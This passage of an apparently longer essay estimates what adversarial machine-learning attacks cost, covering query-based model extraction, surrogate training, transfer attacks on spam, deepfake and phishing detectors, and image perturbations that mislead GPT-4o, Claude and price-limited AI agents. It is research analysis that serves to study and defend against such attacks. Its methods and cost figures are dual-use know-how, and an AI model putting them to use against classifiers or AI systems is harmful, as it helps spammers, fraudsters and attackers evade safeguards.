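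Public accusations against foreign AI companies have so far centered on distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported one such warning in September. The accused companies may have found it cheaper or less risky to query a model millions of times than to steal its file. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model file, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

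## What does it cost to get data for a surrogate?

An attacker who can't get the model file may need to train a surrogate, which takes inputs, such as emails, and a label for each. The attacker can get the labels by querying the target, but has to find the inputs first. A spammer has plenty of spam, but few of the private, legitimate emails that a spam filter is also trained on.

The most useful inputs are in-distribution, meaning the same kind of data the target was trained on. This data is easy to get if the target recognizes cats and dogs, but very hard if it processes a hospital's access log.

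### What a labeled example costs

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, ask whether copying a model through queries is really cheaper than developing one. They calculate the cost of data in the same way for the developer and the attacker:

cost = n × (price per label + collection cost per item)

Here n is the number of examples. The attacker's price per label is whatever the target's owner charges for a query. If we leave out the cost of training, copying saves money only if the attacker spends less on data than the developer did.

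Their example is CIFAR-10, a research collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They count gathering the data as free because anyone can download such photographs. Labeling all 60,000 would have cost about $2,000 through Google's service or $2,400 through Amazon's, which charged four cents per image.

An attacker with no suitable photographs could send computer-generated images, but the method Shafran and colleagues consider needs 20 million of them. It saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012 ($2,400 / 20,000,000). The paper attributes the $2,400 price to Google, but it is Amazon's. Google's price would lower the limit to $0.0001. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to 80 cents per label.

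The break-even price of 80 cents is too high, because 3,000 photographs are not enough for a full copy. In the paper's experiments, an attacker with 10% of the target's training images built a copy that was right 79.21% of the time, while the target was right 95.54% of the time. With half the images, the copy reached 92.09%. Half of 60,000 is 30,000, which lowers the break-even price to eight cents.

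These limits also depend on what labels cost elsewhere, which varies widely. Wring's *SageMaker Ground Truth* (2026) lists image labels from $0.012 each at Amazon's labeling service, the same price Sun and colleagues used in their 2020 estimate for phone apps. That is a vendor's starting price and may not include all of Amazon's charges. According to *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025), the service can also improve accuracy by taking a majority vote, which means paying several people to label the same image.

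Software is even cheaper if it can recognize the right classes. AWS's price page for its image recognition service, *Amazon Rekognition*, lists $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month and $0.0008 after that. The table applies these prices, and the highest price that Sun and colleagues found (84 cents), to the CIFAR-10 example.

| Price of a label elsewhere | Cost of labeling 60,000 images | Highest query price at which 20 million queries save money | Highest query price at which 3,000 queries save money |
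|---|---|---|---|
| $0.84 | $50,400 | $0.0025 | $16.80 |
| $0.04 | $2,400 | $0.00012 | $0.80 |
| $0.012 | $720 | $0.000036 | $0.24 |
| $0.001 | $60 | $0.000003 | $0.02 |

At Rekognition's prices, 20 million queries would cost about $16,000, or somewhat less with further volume discounts. Spending that much to save $2,400 in labels makes no sense, but it could be worthwhile for an attacker who earns more than that from the attack. The hypothetical spammer, who earns $2.90 per email, would recover $16,000 after about 5,500 emails, but would still take a cheaper route if there was one.

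Collecting inputs isn't quite free either, even when they are ordinary photographs. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, built six collections of images from Google and Bing to study how attacks transfer. They downloaded an average of 14,264 images per collection, removed 254 duplicates, and checked the rest by hand, removing another 1,854 that were drawings, of poor quality or of the wrong thing. If checking an image takes two seconds, each collection requires almost eight hours of work. At the engineer's wage of $62 an hour from the earlier phishing example, each usable image costs four cents, as much as Amazon's label. At the Russian average wage of $5.47, it costs about a third of a cent. The search term also provides a label, so the attacker may not need to query the target.

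### Suitable inputs or clever queries?

Researchers have put much effort into choosing queries that reveal as much as possible about the target. Shafran and colleagues suspected that the data available to the attacker mattered more. They tested this mainly on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model judges how two sentences relate.

The basic attacker has a random share of the target's training data, sends it to the target and trains a copy on the answers. Other attackers also send data of another kind, up to the size of the original training set. For CIFAR-10, this extra data was random noise, photographs of house numbers or photographs from a related collection. For MNLI, it was random letters, random words or sentences from Wikipedia.

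Unrelated data helped attackers who had few real training images. With 1% of the real images, an attacker who used images of house numbers for the remaining queries built a copy with 75.33% accuracy, although none of the ten classes involves house numbers. Using random noise instead gave only 47.24%. With 10% of the real images, adding random noise raised accuracy from 79.21% to 82.56%. With half of them, no kind of additional data improved accuracy by more than 1.4%.

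House numbers can help because a model applies the same learned rules to every input, including those it was never meant for. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that separates two classes by a line. If the line stays straight outside the region that matters, two queries anywhere are enough to find it. If it bends once on each side of that region, the attacker needs at least six queries, and if it bends twice on each side, at least ten. The attacker needs these extra queries because they don't know where the region begins and so can't skip the parts outside it.

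To test this on real models, they altered the target so that its answers outside its task would be misleading. The altered target returned the true answer when the original model was confident about an input, and a false one otherwise. Similar inputs received similar false answers, to make the deception harder for the attacker to notice. This removed most of the benefit of unsuitable data. Attackers who sent it did about as well as those who had sent only their real training data, and sometimes worse, because they had learned false rules. The effect was weaker for random words and Wikipedia sentences, which resemble the real inputs of the language task. A company that did this to its own model would also mislead honest customers whenever the model was unsure.

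Shafran and colleagues then compared three sources of labels for an attacker with real training data: the target's probabilities for every class, its top answer alone, and the correct labels from the original collection. All three produced copies that were about equally accurate and learned about equally fast, so querying the target only saves such an attacker the price of labeling. Probabilities mainly help an attacker with poor data. They raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24% for the attacker with 1% of the real images and random noise.

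Shafran and colleagues conclude that already having in-distribution data matters more than how an attacker chooses queries. They report that even sophisticated methods of choosing which images to label improve results on CIFAR-10 by no more than 7% when 5% of the collection is labeled. This is good evidence about accuracy on a few standard tasks. But they didn't use their copies to prepare attacks, and better ways of producing artificial inputs have appeared since.

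### Generating the inputs

The method that needs 20 million queries is a form of data-free extraction, in which the attacker collects no inputs and instead trains two models together. A generator produces images, and a second model learns to imitate the target's outputs on them. The generator is trained to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ, since the imitation can learn most from those. The generator starts untrained, so the attacker pays for thousands of answers about noise. The attacker also can't see the target's weights, and so needs more queries to find out which changes to an image would increase the difference.

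A ready-made image generator avoids the first of these problems. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) use Stable Diffusion, a free model that generates pictures from descriptions. They search its internal settings for pictures that the target classifies with low confidence, make slight variations of each, and train the surrogate on the target's outputs. The table shows how often the surrogate's predictions matched the target's when the target returned probabilities. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

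| Target's task | Source of the inputs | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Public photographs | 41.2% | 62.1% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generator trained from scratch | 33.5% | 70.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stable Diffusion | 58.3% | 79.4% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Public photographs | 19.5% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Generator trained from scratch | 9.2% | 24.5% | 46.8% |
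| CIFAR-100 | Stable Diffusion | 28.4% | 53.6% | 65.1% |
| Traffic signs | Public photographs | 50.5% | 82.3% | 97.4% |
| Traffic signs | Generator trained from scratch | 46.7% | 88.4% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | Stable Diffusion | 72.1% | 91.2% | 97.8% |

The ready-made generator has a large advantage at 2,000 queries but almost no advantage at 100,000 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. At a tenth of a cent each, 100,000 queries cost $100, while 20 million cost about $16,000. Thesia and Suthar also report results for targets that return only their top answer. Those results are harder to interpret because the search they describe uses the target's probabilities to measure its uncertainty.

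The results for generators trained from scratch look optimistic. Thesia and Suthar report 33.5% agreement after 2,000 queries, but in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same older method hardly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries.

Shi and colleagues use Stable Diffusion more simply. They prompt it with "a photo of a" followed by a class name, so each picture comes with a label. A surrogate trained on 200,000 of these pictures reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any queries to the target, about the same as Shafran and colleagues' attacker achieved with 10% of the real training images. Using 5,000 queries raised accuracy to 88.8% if the target returned probabilities, but only to 81.5% if it returned just its top answer. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 45.5% without queries and 60.5% with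 150,000, compared with 79.9% for the target.

A "data-free" attack still relies on data that someone else has collected. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of photographs, many of which show the same sorts of things as CIFAR-10. Thesia and Suthar cite medical and industrial images as cases where an attacker finds no suitable public data, but they tested their method only on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. It may work much less well on X-rays, and an image generator is no use against a malware detector.

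The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that data-free extraction is no longer limited to images. For text, the attacker can have a language model write the inputs. A spammer could ask one for thousands of ordinary business emails, though these would lack the peculiarities of the mail a particular company receives.

### When the surrogate only has to help an attack

An attacker's surrogate doesn't have to be accurate, and longer training can make it less useful. Shi and colleagues trained a surrogate on generated pictures, saved it every five rounds, and attacked the target with each saved version. The surrogate's accuracy rose throughout training, but the attack success rate rose quickly during the first five rounds and then gradually fell, so they advise attackers to stop training early.

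With 150,000 queries, the newer method's surrogate produced adversarial examples that fooled the CIFAR-10 target up to 70.8% of the time, compared with at most 19.5% for a surrogate from the older data-free method. Suitable inputs seem to matter for attacks too, but the training methods also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the inputs.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, directly studied the effect of using different data. They considered attackers who cannot query the target. Their example is a patient who wants to obtain drugs by fooling a hospital's model that judges pain from facial expressions. The patient can photograph faces but doesn't know which images the model was trained on or which categories of pain it uses.

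They trained pairs of surrogate and target models with the same design and varied how many classes and training images the two shared. They then measured how far adversarial examples made on the surrogate lowered the target's accuracy. The table shows how this drop correlated with the overlap. A value near 1 means attacks worked better with more overlap, and a negative value means they tended to work worse.

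| Image collection | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing training images with the target helped the attacker on three of the four collections, and strongly on two. On CIFAR-10, attacks worked better with no shared images than with complete overlap, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their test was also mild, because the attacker's and target's images came from the same collection even when none were shared. Photos that a patient took of friends at home would differ much more from the hospital's data.

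The more consistent finding is that results varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. This variation matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt, who has to plan for a bad outcome and needs a higher average success rate to justify the preparation. A spammer can send a few test emails and give up if they fail, but a patient who is caught may not get a second chance.

Richards and colleagues also offer the attacker a partial solution. Their modified attack repeatedly hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes while calculating each alteration, so that the result doesn't depend on classes the target may lack. This removed most of the variation caused by unknown classes, and success then rose steadily with the amount of shared data. The modified attack needs more computing time, because every step of the calculation takes 100 smaller ones.

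Alecci and colleagues tested a more realistic difference in data by training some models on Google images and others on Bing images. They trained 72 models on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran about 13,000 tests with them. The search engine made little visible difference for cats and dogs. For telling men from women, attacks prepared on Bing images did better against models trained on Google images than the other way round. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters, but its statistical test is hard to follow because it reports a significant difference for cats and dogs, where the two curves almost coincide.

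Attacks could still succeed when the surrogate's and target's images came from different sources. On the men and women task, the most transferable attack succeeded almost every time in four of eight situations. These appear to be the four in which surrogate and target had the same architecture, and in two of them the images came from different search engines. A different architecture reduced success much more than a different image source did.

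The balance of classes in the target's training data also mattered. When one class had four times as many examples as the other, attackers could easily disguise the rare class as the common one, whatever the proportions in their own data, but the reverse was extremely difficult. This favors criminals who want malicious files to pass as harmless, since malicious files are usually much rarer. However, Alecci and colleagues studied only images.

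*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applies the same approach to five models that detect faked faces and gives average success rates for three attacks.

| Situation | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, familiar faces | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different model, familiar faces | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same model, unfamiliar faces | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
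| Different model, unfamiliar faces | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

The last two rows don't show whether attackers need the defender's kind of data, though Serrano and colleagues take them as proof that attackers don't. They trained all the surrogates and targets on one collection of faces and took only the images under attack from another, so the attacker always had exactly the right training data. The detectors were also noticeably worse at judging the unfamiliar faces even before the attack, so some of the counted successes may be mistakes they would have made anyway.

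Hardening the detectors with FGSM examples, a common defense, lowered that attack's success from 71.7% to 31.5% on familiar faces but raised it from 48.4% to 66.1% on unfamiliar ones. Richards and colleagues similarly found that hardened targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones when surrogate and target shared few classes. An attacker who loses some success against ordinary targets by using data unlike theirs may therefore regain it when the target is hardened.

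### What published attacks assume about data

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what the attacker has at the start. The criteria are whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the answers are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. Quality is the degree of overlap with the target's training data (none, partial or complete). Complete overlap means the data come from the same source, even if the individual images differ. Quantity is either sufficient or insufficient to train a useful model.

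| Overlap with the target's data | Too little data to train a useful model | Enough data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many attacks, most of which use no data at all | No attacks |
| Partial | A few attacks | No attacks |
| Complete | Many attacks | Many attacks |

When an attacker downloads a ready-made surrogate, the survey classifies the attacker by the data used to train the surrogate. It therefore treats someone who uses a public model trained on the target's training data as having complete overlap with that data, even if they have none of the images.

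No attack in the survey assumes plenty of data with limited overlap. Suya and colleagues call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because attackers can usually gather a lot of roughly similar data from the internet but can rarely sample from a private collection. The 200,000 generated images that Shi and colleagues used in 2025 nearly fill this gap, at least for everyday objects.

Complete overlap is the most studied case among attacks without queries. The published success rates for this case don't account for the cost of getting the data, and an attacker without it may do worse. Suppose the spammer expects 40% of altered emails to get through because a paper reports that rate for a surrogate with complete overlap, but a surrogate trained on other people's mail achieves only 27%. The average profit per email falls from $2.90 to $1.47, and the number of emails needed to recover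 $20,000 of preparation rises from about 6,900 to about 13,600. With 10,000 emails to send, the spammer could pay up to $14,300 for the right data and be no worse off. That would buy labels for more than 350,000 emails at four cents each, but no labeling service sells the private emails themselves.

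## What does it cost to train a surrogate model?

An attacker who has inputs and labels can train a surrogate whose outputs resemble the target's, then use it to prepare adversarial examples to try on the target. Against a simple target, the computing for both steps can cost less than a dollar. Training dozens of large models from scratch would cost far more, but attackers can often download such models for free.

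### The two-step attack

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the attack on MetaMind, a commercial service. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service took 36 hours to train a model that they could not inspect. The model classified 94.97% of digits correctly. For each query, it returned a single digit, with no probabilities.

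The simulated attacker started with very little data, either 150 images from the same public collection or 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop's trackpad. The attacker had the target label these images and trained a small surrogate on them. For each image, the attacker then calculated which pixel changes would most affect the surrogate's answer and made a copy with small changes of that kind. The target labeled the copies, and the attacker trained the surrogate again on the larger collection.

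Each round doubles the number of images, so n images become n × 2^ρ after ρ rounds. Six rounds starting from the 100 hand-drawn digits took 6,400 queries. By the same formula, six rounds would take 9,600 queries for the attacker who started with 150 images.

Adversarial examples from the 150-image surrogate fooled MetaMind's model 84.24% of the time, and those from the surrogate built with hand-drawn digits fooled it 78.72% of the time. Each pixel's brightness could change by up to 30% of the full range, which left the digits readable. These rates include digits the model would have misread anyway, but it misread only about 5% of unaltered digits.

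Papernot and colleagues then attacked digit-reading models that Amazon and Google had trained for them. They tried both a neural network and a much simpler logistic regression as surrogates.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
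| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

At a tenth of a cent per query, the price of image recognition in the earlier data example, these attacks cost 80 cents, $2 and $6.40. Against Amazon, the attacker with the simple surrogate gained a quarter of a percentage point by paying for 6,400 queries instead of 800. The 2,000-query attacks used a refinement that stops the doubling after three rounds and adds 400 images in each later round. This reduces the number of queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

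Traffic signs needed more queries because the images were larger and there were 43 kinds of sign. The attacker started with 500 or 1,000 images, which six rounds turned into 32,000 or 64,000. The attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time, and the surrogate that started with 500 images did as well as the others or better, so doubling the query bill from $32 to $64 did not improve the success rate.

These are small tasks by today's standards, and nobody tried to block the queries. The experiments show that an attacker can train a surrogate with very few resources when the target is simple and queries are unrestricted.

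### Why some surrogates work better than others

The MetaMind surrogates were poor at recognizing digits. The one that started with 150 images classified 81.20% of digits correctly, and the one that started with hand-drawn digits classified only 67.00% correctly, yet their attack success rates differed by less than six percentage points.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain what matters instead. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and an attacker alters an input to raise it. The gradient is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and its size is how fast the loss rises. An attacker who can't see the target's gradient follows the surrogate's. For a small change of size ε,

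rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With a perfect copy of the target, θ is zero and cos θ is 1. At an angle of 60 degrees, the same change to the input does half as much damage.

The size of the target's gradient depends on how the defender trained the model, so the attacker can't improve it, but the attacker can look for a surrogate whose gradient points in nearly the same direction. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss, with many small peaks that arise by chance from its training data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail even against a model of the same design trained on other data. Simpler models have smoother losses and typically make better surrogates, according to their study of digits, faces and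 Android malware.

A surrogate that takes less computation to train can therefore be better than one that takes more. This fits the result against Amazon, whose model turned out to be a logistic regression too. But a surrogate can be too simple for the task. Papernot and colleagues compared nine neural networks as surrogates for a digit reader. A surrogate with the target's own design achieved 76%. Five others with convolutional layers, the usual components for processing images, achieved between 61% and 66%, and three without such layers achieved between 43% and 54%. The paper's claim that the choice of design has a limited effect is true only among the designs that suit images.

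An attack calculated on a surrogate can even succeed more often than one calculated on the target's own weights. Papernot and colleagues hardened a digit reader by training it on slightly altered images. A quick attack calculated on the hardened model itself succeeded 10% of the time, while the same attack calculated on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. The hardening had hidden which changes to an image would fool the model without removing the weakness, and an attacker could still find those changes with the surrogate. Training the model on larger alterations cut the surrogate attack's success to 1.3%, though that surrogate would have taken just as much work to train.

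### The computing bill

The attacker's bill for training is

cost = number of surrogates × hours per surrogate × hourly price

The examples here assume a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour. The real price depends on the processor and the provider, and the total cost changes in proportion to that price.

A linear surrogate for a spam filter is a small example. In the experiments in *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021), an entire attack on a spam filter, including repeated retraining of the surrogate, took at most 607 seconds on a standard computer. At $3 an hour, that is 51 cents, and an ordinary computer would be cheaper to rent than a graphics processor.

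For the large example, suppose an attacker trains 64 image classifiers from scratch and each takes 100 hours on one processor, an invented figure. At $3 an hour, the bill is 64 × 100 × $3, or $19,200. Failed runs add to that, so if the attacker needs three tries to get each classifier right, the bill rises to $57,600.

The attacker may not need a separate training run for every surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that takes an ordinary trained model, keeps training it in unusually large steps, and saves its weights along the way. Each saved set of weights can serve as a slightly different surrogate. However, these surrogates all have the same design and may share the same weaknesses.

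Retraining the small surrogate costs 51 cents in computing, so a spammer who retrains it every week to keep up with a changing filter pays about $27 a year. Retraining all 64 classifiers every week would cost almost $1 million a year.

### Training and attacking at the same time

An attacker with a limited number of queries has to decide when to stop improving the surrogate and start attacking. Papernot and colleagues fixed the number of training rounds in advance. With AMEBA, Calzavara and colleagues' method, the attacker makes this decision again before each query.

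The attacker starts with a surrogate trained on 100 of the target's answers. Each further query either gets another label for training or tries an adversarial example on the target. A program chooses between the two based on how often each has succeeded. A training query succeeds if it makes the surrogate better at predicting the target's answers, and an attack query succeeds if it fools the target. Before each query, the program draws a random estimate of each success rate and picks the option with the higher estimate. The estimates vary widely when they are based on few results, so the program keeps trying both options at first and later settles on the better one.

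Calzavara and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 queries in total, counting the first 100. They compared AMEBA with 15 fixed plans that used between 100 and 800 queries for training. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with AMEBA and with the best fixed plan.

| Data | Target model | Change allowed | Best fixed plan | AMEBA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Random forest | Smaller | 245 | 395 | 61% |
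| Spam | Random forest | Larger | 462 | 560 | 21% |
| Spam | Logistic regression | Smaller | 186 | 326 | 75% |
| Wine quality | Random forest | Smaller | 230 | 241 | 5% |
| Wine quality | Random forest | Larger | 406 | 454 | 12% |
| RNA sequences | Random forest | Smaller | 290 | 411 | 42% |
| RNA sequences | Random forest | Larger | 475 | 560 | 18% |

A real attacker wouldn't know the best fixed plan in advance, so AMEBA's gain over a guessed plan could be larger. But much of AMEBA's advantage on the spam data comes from retries. If an email can't yet fool the surrogate, AMEBA puts it back in the queue and tries again after the surrogate has improved. Without retries, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed plan against two of the three spam filters.

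The fixed plans also had fewer emails to work with, because they took their training examples from the same 900 emails they were going to attack, while AMEBA took them from a separate set. A fixed plan could therefore run out of suitable emails before using all its queries. A spammer with plenty of spam would probably gain less from AMEBA than the table suggests.

The experiment also counted any mistake by the filter as a success, including classing legitimate emails as spam, which doesn't help a spammer. The program altered numerical descriptions of the emails rather than their text, so a spammer would still have to write emails that matched the altered descriptions.

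AMEBA can also let the attacker try an attack sooner. With a fixed plan of 500 training queries, the attacker has used half the query budget before finding out whether any attack works. With AMEBA, the first attempt can come after as few as 100 training queries, and the attacker can give up soon afterward if attempts keep failing. However, early attempts rely on a weaker surrogate, and a failed attack may warn the defender.

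### Picking the closest existing model

An attacker who already has several models could use the one most like the target instead of training another. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) proposes a way to find that model with queries.

The attacker takes 128 reference images, makes 1,000 variations of each by altering patches, and sends them all to the target. For each reference image, a simple linear model then summarizes how the patches affect the target's answer. The 128 summaries form a signature, which the attacker compares with the signatures of their own models. The method needs the target's scores or probabilities, so it wouldn't have worked on MetaMind's model.

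Severi and colleagues tested 13 ready-made models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Attacks transferred more often when the surrogate's signature was closer to the target's. The average correlation between the distance between signatures and attack success was −0.594, where −1 would mean distance predicted success perfectly. The correlation was −0.871 for one target but 0.026 for another, where the signature did not help predict success. They found the same general pattern against a commercial service whose design they did not know.

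They present the method as a way to save queries but report correlations, not a measured saving. The signature takes 128,000 queries, or $128 at a tenth of a cent each. A less precise version with 32 reference images takes 32,000 queries, or $32. The attacker pays this once per target. Black-box attacks without a surrogate typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per adversarial example, according to the NIST figure given earlier. Even at 1,000 queries per example, the full signature would save queries overall only after 128 successful examples. At 100, it would take about 1,280.

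Testing the models directly would often take fewer queries than using a signature. An attacker could prepare 100 adversarial examples on each of the 13 models and send them to the target, using 1,300 queries to find out which surrogate works best. At 100 queries per model, the full signature saves queries only if the attacker has more than 1,280 models to choose from, and the smaller one only if the attacker has more than 320. An advantage of the signature is that none of its queries is an attempted attack, although a defender may still notice thousands of versions of the same picture.

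### Downloading surrogates

An attacker who downloads surrogate models pays neither to train them nor to query the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that owners usually guard their models' weights and can counter query-based attacks by limiting how fast customers send queries. Neither measure stops an attacker from using a published model to prepare an attack.

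Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 published image classifiers at once. An adversarial example that fools many different models is more likely to fool one more. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

ASR = α × log T + C

Here α and C are constants that depend on the target and the attack. Every doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from one surrogate to two helps as much as going from 32 to 64. With only a few surrogates, success varied widely with the choice of surrogates. The straight-line pattern also requires a method that stops the changes computed from different surrogates from canceling each other out.

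This pattern limits how many surrogates are worth training. Suppose it also holds for spam filters, and each doubling adds five percentage points to the success rate. For the invented spammer, who gains $10 from each success and loses $1 from each failure, five points on 10,000 emails are worth $5,500. If each surrogate costs $300 to train, going from 16 to 32 is worthwhile because it costs $4,800, but going from 32 to 64 costs $9,600, more than the spammer would gain. If the spammer can download the surrogates, he pays nothing for training, and the only limit is the computing needed to use them all.

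Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial AI models that describe images. Their surrogates were 12 published versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. If training each version took 10,000 processor-hours (another invented figure) at $3 an hour, training all 12 would have cost $360,000, but an attacker pays only to download them.

The aim was to make the commercial model mention an object that wasn't in the picture. GPT-4o mentioned a cat 99% of the time and a car 52% of the time. The average over five objects was 86% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Halving the change allowed to each pixel lowered the averages to 47% and 38%. These models date from 2024, and the counts include pictures with visible distortion.

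In more recent experiments, additional surrogates also help, but by very different amounts. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) alters images to make AI agents ignore price limits. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attacks leading models that handle both images and text. *JECA^2* (2026) attacks models that detect faked images and explain their verdicts, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) attacks models that classify medical images.

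| Paper | Success with one surrogate | Success with more |
|---|---|---|
| *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, against GPT-4o | 13% or 16%, depending on the surrogate | 41% with two, 43% with three, 45% with four |
| *One Attack to Fool Them All* | 60.0% | 81.4% with three |
| *JECA^2* | 38.5% | 45.2% with several |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | About 81% | 92.3% with several |

Against GPT-4o, the second surrogate added at least 25 points and the third and fourth added only two each, so an attacker may need just a few models. Attacks can also fail to transfer outside a family of similar models. *JECA^2* reports only limited success against commercial services whose workings are secret.

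A better attack method can help more than additional surrogates. With one surrogate, *One Attack to Fool Them All* beat the 46.2% that an older method achieved with three. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also got clear gains from choosing a few strong surrogates that complement each other. Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so the researchers discarded weak models first and then tested the rest in stages. Even when models are free, choosing among them can take an attacker some time.

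### Paying for each attack instead

An attacker who downloads surrogate models does not pay to train them but has to run them for every altered image, which takes longer with more surrogates. Much of the computing cost is therefore ongoing rather than upfront.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, reduced the computation needed to attack with many surrogates. Their attack alters an image in ten small steps, each using four models chosen at random from 20 downloaded ones. With one common attack technique, four fixed models fooled the targets 72.6% of the time on average. Choosing four at random for each step raised this to 88.4% with about the same computation, while using all 20 at every step raised it to 93.2% with five times as much. This technique gained the most from changing the models; the average gain across eight techniques was 8.5 percentage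 points. Success rose more slowly as the pool grew beyond 20 models.

The changing set raised the success rate from 40% to 52% against Qwen and from 39% to 50% against ChatGLM, both commercial models. An attacker who relied on the 88.4% laboratory result would have considerably overestimated the success rate against these models.

Altering 1,000 images with the changing set took 5.9 minutes, or about 30 cents at $3 an hour. *One Attack to Fool Them All* needs about 245 seconds for a single image, or 20 cents, which is almost 700 times as much per image. Neither cost matters much to an attacker who earns $10 per success, but one who earns a few cents would profit only with the cheaper method.

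Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) also take an economic approach to attacks in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* and loosen several restrictions in earlier research that they consider unrealistic.

A cheaper, weaker attack can be the rational choice. In figures from Yang and colleagues, using all 20 models at every step raises the computing cost for 1,000 images from about 30 cents to $1.48 and fools the target 48 more times, so each additional success costs about 2.5 cents. An attacker who earns less than that from a success is better off with the weaker attack, even with all 20 models already on disk.

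## What do people, accounts and tools cost?

The queries and computing for an attack on a simple target often cost less than $10. Labor usually costs much more, and the accounts used in the attack can too. Queries and processor time are easy to count because computers log them, but few researchers record how many hours they spent on an attack.

### A contest that counted queries

In 2021, specialists in machine learning security ran a contest in evading phishing detectors. Each team received ten phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. Teams had to change the pages' code so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. For each query, a detector returned the probability that the page was phishing, and a team succeeded if that probability was below 0.1. The organizers judged teams by their successes and by how few queries they used.

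Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the contest's records. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The table's last column uses the price from earlier examples, a tenth of a cent per query.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Price of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | $0.32 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | $0.34 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | $0.61 |
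| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | $9.98 |

The winners had the cheapest attack by number of queries, but not by time. Two people working for 42 days make at most 84 person-days, seven times the 12 that third place needed. (The paper gives a factor of eight.)

The 84 days overstate the winners' work, because the team deliberately waited to see how the others did. If we count only the days between first and last submission, the winners took 22 person-days and third place took 7. Even these figures are a poor measure of hours worked, since the organizers logged only submissions, not what anyone did before or between them.

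The leading team finished on day 41 with 343 queries, and seven hours later the eventual winners submitted nine pages that fooled every detector. The winners wrote that they had first thought of copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader had needed. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the winners only started work then.

The contest's rules gave teams a reason, which a real phisher doesn't have, to work hard at saving queries. Once the third-placed team had finished with 608 queries, anyone who wanted to win had to use fewer. The winners' queries would have cost $9.66 less than the fourth-placed team's, enough to pay an engineer for about nine minutes at $62 an hour, the wage in the earlier phishing example. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries and, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, needed little human effort,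 so its method may have been the cheapest for a criminal who pays for labor.

Using few queries matters more when the defender watches for automation, as Facebook does. Even then, labor can cost more than the queries. If the person in third place worked just one hour a day for 12 days, the labor would cost $744 at the engineer's wage, and the queries would cost 61 cents.

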